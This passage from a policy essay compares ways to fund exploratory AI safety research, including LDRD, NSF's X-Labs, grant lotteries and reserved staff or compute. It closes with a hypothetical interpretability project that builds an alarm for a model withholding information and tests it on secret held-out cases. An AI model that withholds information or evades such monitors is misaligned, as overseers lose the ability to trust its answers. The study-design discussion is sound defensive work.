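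Projects still face annual checks. At the time of the 2014 audit, Livermore submitted a data sheet every year for each project, listing expected results, results so far and the work proposed for the coming year. A federal official then compared the year's accomplishments with the work proposed the year before. A team could pass this check with a negative result if it had run the experiment it proposed, but it would have had to explain dropping its plan for a better one. Some laboratories are stricter. JLab's *Laboratory Directed Research & Development* explains that projects there must compete again every year and normally end within 36 months.

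Audits have found the program well run. GAO's *National Laboratories* (2001) reviewed 25 randomly chosen projects at five laboratories and found that all of them met the department's guidelines. The Inspector General's 2014 audit found no control failures, but it covered only 8 of Livermore's 517 projects, and the auditors had not picked them at random. In 2017 an advisory panel praised the program but wanted the laboratories to track its long-term impact more systematically (Ambrose, *DOE Lab-Directed R&D Program Praised in Official Review*, 2017). The clearest benefit was in recruitment, since LDRD supported 31 percent of the laboratories' postdoctoral researchers in fiscal 2016. None of these reviews compared LDRD research with what the same money would have bought in ordinary programs.

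Directors can also use their freedom cautiously. GAO found that the laboratories generally gave the least money to their riskiest work. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory put about two-thirds of its LDRD money into projects aligned with its main research areas and set aside about $500,000 of roughly $12 million a year for highly innovative ideas.

A state AI laboratory could copy Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) without helping safety research. Its director could spend the whole fund on untested training methods, which are exploratory but also capability work. LDRD keeps specified research from displacing open-ended research, so a government that also wants to protect safety research from capability work needs a separate rule.

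### Longer terms and NSF's two experiments

A funder can also commit to supporting a person or an institution for five years or more. This removes the threat of an early cut-off, which in Manso's model is enough to push a team back to a known method. The best evidence for long commitments is the record of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's scientists, though they also had more money and prestige than their peers.

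Long grants leave less room for newcomers. A fund that can support ten teams at a time has five openings a year with two-year grants, but only two with five-year grants. In a young field such as alignment, nobody yet knows who the best researchers are, so committing to the first ten teams for that long could be a serious mistake.

The National Science Foundation began two large experiments in 2026. In May it announced X-Labs, independent research organizations on which it expects to spend $1.5 billion over a decade. In August it offered more than $1.5 billion on more flexible terms through 12 calls for foundational research.

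| | X-Labs | Flexible grants |
|---|---|---|
| Term | 9 to 12 months of preparation, then 24 to 36 months, with possible renewal | Up to five years where the science justifies it, or a rapid short grant to test an idea |
| Size | Up to $1.5 million for preparation, then up to $50 million a year | No standard size in the announcement |
| Milestones | Mostly quantitative after the preparation phase, with payment on completion | None in the announcement |
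| Who decides | An NSF Agreements Officer, using a ranking by NSF's technical team, which outside and federal experts advise | NSF staff, after merit review |

X-Labs gives teams a lot of independence from universities and companies. Before the main phase, NSF uses an "autonomy factor test" to check who controls a team's money, hiring, research direction and intellectual property. A team should be able to make decisions in days, without a parent institution's approval.

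Teams get much less independence from the agency. In the main phase, NSF pays partly for quarterly reports, but the larger part of the money depends on "progress milestones" with measurable and verifiable criteria. A lab eligible for $20 million a year, including $4 million for reports, would receive $12 million if it missed half of its progress milestones by value. The agency expects even good teams to miss some ambitious milestones, lets them renegotiate, and doesn't require them to meet every milestone for renewal. This leniency helps the lab at renewal, but the lab still has to pay its staff until then.

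An earlier proposal by the policy researcher Caleb Watney had looser terms. It called for 25 X-Labs for AI in science, each with a flexible block grant of $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, according to FYI, a science policy news service. The official version kept the name, the upper funding limit and the independent teams, but it replaced the block grant with payment for results. Its goals also include technology platforms that could attract private investment. An interpretability group might win by promising a better tool for inspecting models, but a group of alignment theorists would struggle to win. NSF had not announced AI safety as a topic by September 2026, although it had announced AI for physical systems.

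The flexible grants suit exploratory work better. NSF wants longer awards to free researchers from producing incremental results just to secure the next grant. It also plans to study whether changing the award length, proposal format and review method improves the research. In October NSF (2026) announced an Office of Metascience, which will test ways of funding science and publish what it learns.

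Comparing researchers who request five-year grants with those who request three-year grants would not isolate the effect of the longer term, because those who request five years probably have more ambitious ideas. The agency could instead choose the winners first and then randomly give some of them two extra years. Even then, a five-year grant offers security only if the agency doesn't end it early, and the administration has been trying to make grants easier to end.

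### Lotteries among sound proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund the outstanding ones directly, and choose among the rest at random. This addresses panels' tendency to choose the safer of two good proposals. If the middle group has 20 proposals, 5 of them exploratory, and there is enough money for 8, a cautious panel might fund one exploratory proposal, while a lottery would fund two on average.

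New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award its small Explorer Grants since 2013. In a survey that Mengyao Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63 percent of the applicants who replied accepted the lottery for these grants. Far fewer supported it for other kinds of grants. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in 2022 that awarded its small grants at random among proposals that met a quality threshold. Applications rose significantly, especially from Asian and British Asian researchers. Some people may have applied because they trusted chance more than a panel, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. It also doesn't show that the winners did more adventurous research.

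The UK Metascience Unit, which is part of the British government, ran its own simulations and trials. Its report, *A year in metascience (2025)*, concluded that there was not enough evidence to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool.

A lottery can't help a proposal that reviewers reject before the draw, and they may well reject a strange idea in alignment theory. It also doesn't prevent monthly reporting requirements or early termination. Lotteries are probably best used for small first grants, when reviewers know least about which ideas are good. Using them for renewals would be worse, because a team halfway through a difficult problem could lose its funding by chance.

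### A reserved share of staff or compute

A state laboratory could also guarantee exploratory safety research a fixed share of its staff and computing power. This would protect the research when a manager is short of chips and another team has a deadline. A government pledge of this kind would need a yearly schedule and an outside auditor, both of which OpenAI's compute pledge lacked.

The 5 percent minimum for the weapons laboratories is already a reserved share in law. Ambrose reports that the LDRD director at Los Alamos said Congress had never set a minimum before. The laboratories were already spending more than 5 percent, so the rule probably did little to increase spending, but it protects against a cut. When Congress lowered the ceiling to 4 percent for fiscal 2000, LDRD spending at the nine main laboratories fell from $281 million to $197 million in a year.

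Overhead can reduce how much research a reserved share pays for. For some years, LDRD projects had to pay part of the laboratories' general overhead. If overhead adds a third to the cost of research, a 6 percent share of the budget pays for research worth only 4.5 percent. A 2022 amendment to the U.S. Code now bars national security laboratories from using the reserved money for general and administrative overhead.

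Relabeling is harder to prevent. A laboratory with 400 technical staff might have to assign 40 of them to exploratory safety research when only 15 do it now. Its managers could hire 25 people, or they could change the job titles of 25 engineers who already build test suites. Either way, the official report would list 40 people.

A government could make this harder by recording who does what before the rule takes effect, so that auditors have a baseline. It could also define exploratory staff by how much freedom they have instead of what they study, much as the X-Labs test does. A researcher would count as exploratory only if no other team sets their deliverables and they can change their question without the training managers' permission. Auditors could then interview a random sample of staff about what they did in the last three months, as GAO interviewed researchers on the LDRD projects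 it had sampled.

A strict definition has drawbacks too. A researcher whose idea became a useful monitoring tool would no longer count toward the quota, so managers might discourage researchers from developing such tools. The laboratory might also fill the quota with weak projects if it can't find enough good researchers. It could start with a small quota and let the exploratory team save unused computing time for later. If unused time went back to the training teams instead, managers would have a reason to make it hard for the exploratory team to use.

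### The case for checks

All these arrangements let someone spend public money without showing early results. A director could use that freedom to fund friends. A team could keep working on a failed idea for years by calling it long-term research, and an official who can't follow the work might not notice.

Discretionary research can also take money from research that the government has directed. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of management of the laboratory directed research and development program* (1997) found that Livermore and the department had generally followed the rules, but that their decisions had increased Livermore's discretionary research, usually $50 million a year, by the equivalent of $19 million, mostly at the expense of research that the department had directed. The extra projects may have been excellent, but an elected government should be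 able to decide how much of its program to give up for them.

Researchers have their own reason to want some checks, because without them officials have little besides old success stories to defend a program when legislators propose a cut. In 2001 the laboratories had no common way to report what LDRD achieved, and GAO concluded that Congress could not readily judge the program's value.

Expert panels can assess things that a score can't measure, as the National Academies argued for basic research. They can ask whether the team tested its idea competently, whether the question is still worth answering and whether the team should stop. To prevent favoritism, some members should come from outside the laboratory, and all should declare any ties to the team and explain their judgments in writing.

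Lower renewal rates for risky research at the National Institutes of Health suggest that panels also become conservative. NSF is testing ways to find unconventional proposals that may not get through panels seeking consensus. It also told its governing board in February 2026 that it struggled to recruit reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies, and that it would start addressing this by revising its conflict-of-interest rules (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). Looser rules would let more people who understand alignment theory review proposals in the field, but more of them would be judging their friends and rivals.

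Adding reviewers makes scores more consistent. In a British trial where applicants reviewed one another, the UK Metascience Unit found that agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale from 0 to 1. NSF, however, has cut its usual minimum from three outside reviewers to two reviewers, and sometimes only one of the two must come from outside, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs*. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, two reviewers like those in the British trial would have an agreement of about 0.3. Consistent scores can still be wrong, since nine reviewers with the same training may all reject a good idea.

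A funder can reduce this conservatism by asking the panel to judge the team's work and its choice of direction separately. A majority could decide whether the team had done competent and honest work, since one enthusiastic reviewer is a poor safeguard against waste. Strong support from one or two members could be enough to approve the direction, which is close to how ARPA-E's managers chose projects. The X-Labs process leaves room for this because each outside reviewer writes a separate summary. Someone at the agency must then have the time and knowledge to weigh the reviewers' disagreements, but in February 2026 NSF had only 65 percent of the staff it had a year earlier.

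### One project planned two ways

In a hypothetical case, a state laboratory gives an interpretability team $2 million a year for three years. The team has found a pattern of internal activity that appears in a small model when it withholds information. Its main hypothesis is that the laboratory's large model has a single such pattern, which appears whatever information the model withholds. If so, the team could use the pattern to build an alarm for withholding.

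The team can create test cases by training the model to withhold particular facts. It sets the alarm to go off in at most 5 percent of honest conversations. In its plan, the team could promise results or tests.

| | Promised results | Promised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Find the pattern in the large model | Finish test conversations of three kinds, while an outside group prepares two more kinds and keeps them secret |
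| Month 12 | Alarm catches 80 percent of planted cases, including unfamiliar kinds | Outside group runs the alarm on its secret cases and reports the result |
| Month 24 | Alarm catches 90 percent in the next model | Outside group prepares new secret cases and tests the best remaining explanation against a cheap alternative, a second AI model that reads the conversation |
| Month 36 | Alarm in use on every model | Hand over a working tool, or the test cases and a record of the rejected explanations |
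| Decisions | Laboratory director, months 12 and 24 | Director, on the advice of five outside experts, months 12 and 24 |
| Reasons to stop | A missed target | No test by the agreed date without a good reason, or no remaining explanation that the experts think worth testing |

The test plan also includes rules for the month 12 result. If the alarm catches at least 80 percent of the secret cases, the team starts building the tool. If it catches between 50 and 80 percent, the team has six months to find out why it misses the rest. If it catches less than 50 percent, the team drops the hypothesis.

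At month 12, the alarm catches 85 percent of the familiar kinds of case but only 31 percent of the secret ones. The alarm has picked up a real pattern, because one that went off at random would catch about 5 percent. But that pattern isn't the general sign of withholding the team was looking for, so the main hypothesis has failed.

The team has another explanation, that the model has a different pattern for each reason to withhold something. An official could truthfully make these reports:

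| | Promised results | Promised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | "The alarm caught 31 percent of unfamiliar cases. The target was 80. We have ended the project." | "The team ran its test on time. Its main explanation was wrong. Outside experts think a second one is worth testing." |
| Year 2 | "We spent nothing on this project." | "An alarm using several patterns caught 58 percent of new secret cases. A second model caught 55 percent. We are funding a final year to see whether they catch the same ones." |
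| Year 3 | "We spent nothing on this project." | "They often catch different ones. Together they caught 74 percent, with up to twice as many false alarms. Our evaluation team now has the tool." |

The results plan has the tidier record, since it cost $2 million and ended on schedule, and no legislator would learn that a second explanation was worth trying. The tests plan cost $6 million and produced a modest tool. With worse luck, the second explanation would have failed too, and the laboratory would have spent $4 million to rule out two ideas. Whether that is a good use of money depends on how much other teams would otherwise have wasted on the same ideas.

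A sensible manager could get much the same outcome under the results plan by rewriting the target after the first year. The tests plan depends less on having such a manager, because everyone agreed in advance what would happen after a failure.

If the promise for month 12 had left out unfamiliar cases, the official could have truthfully reported 85 percent and said the target was met. The laboratory would then have gone on to build an alarm that missed most new kinds of withholding. The tests plan could fail in a similar way if the team wrote all its own test cases and made them easy, so an outside group keeps some of the cases secret.

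If a team can't yet name a test, the laboratory could give it a year of discretionary money before using either plan. The amount would be about what an average LDRD project receives. At the end of the year, the laboratory could ask whether the team has an explanation that someone could prove wrong.
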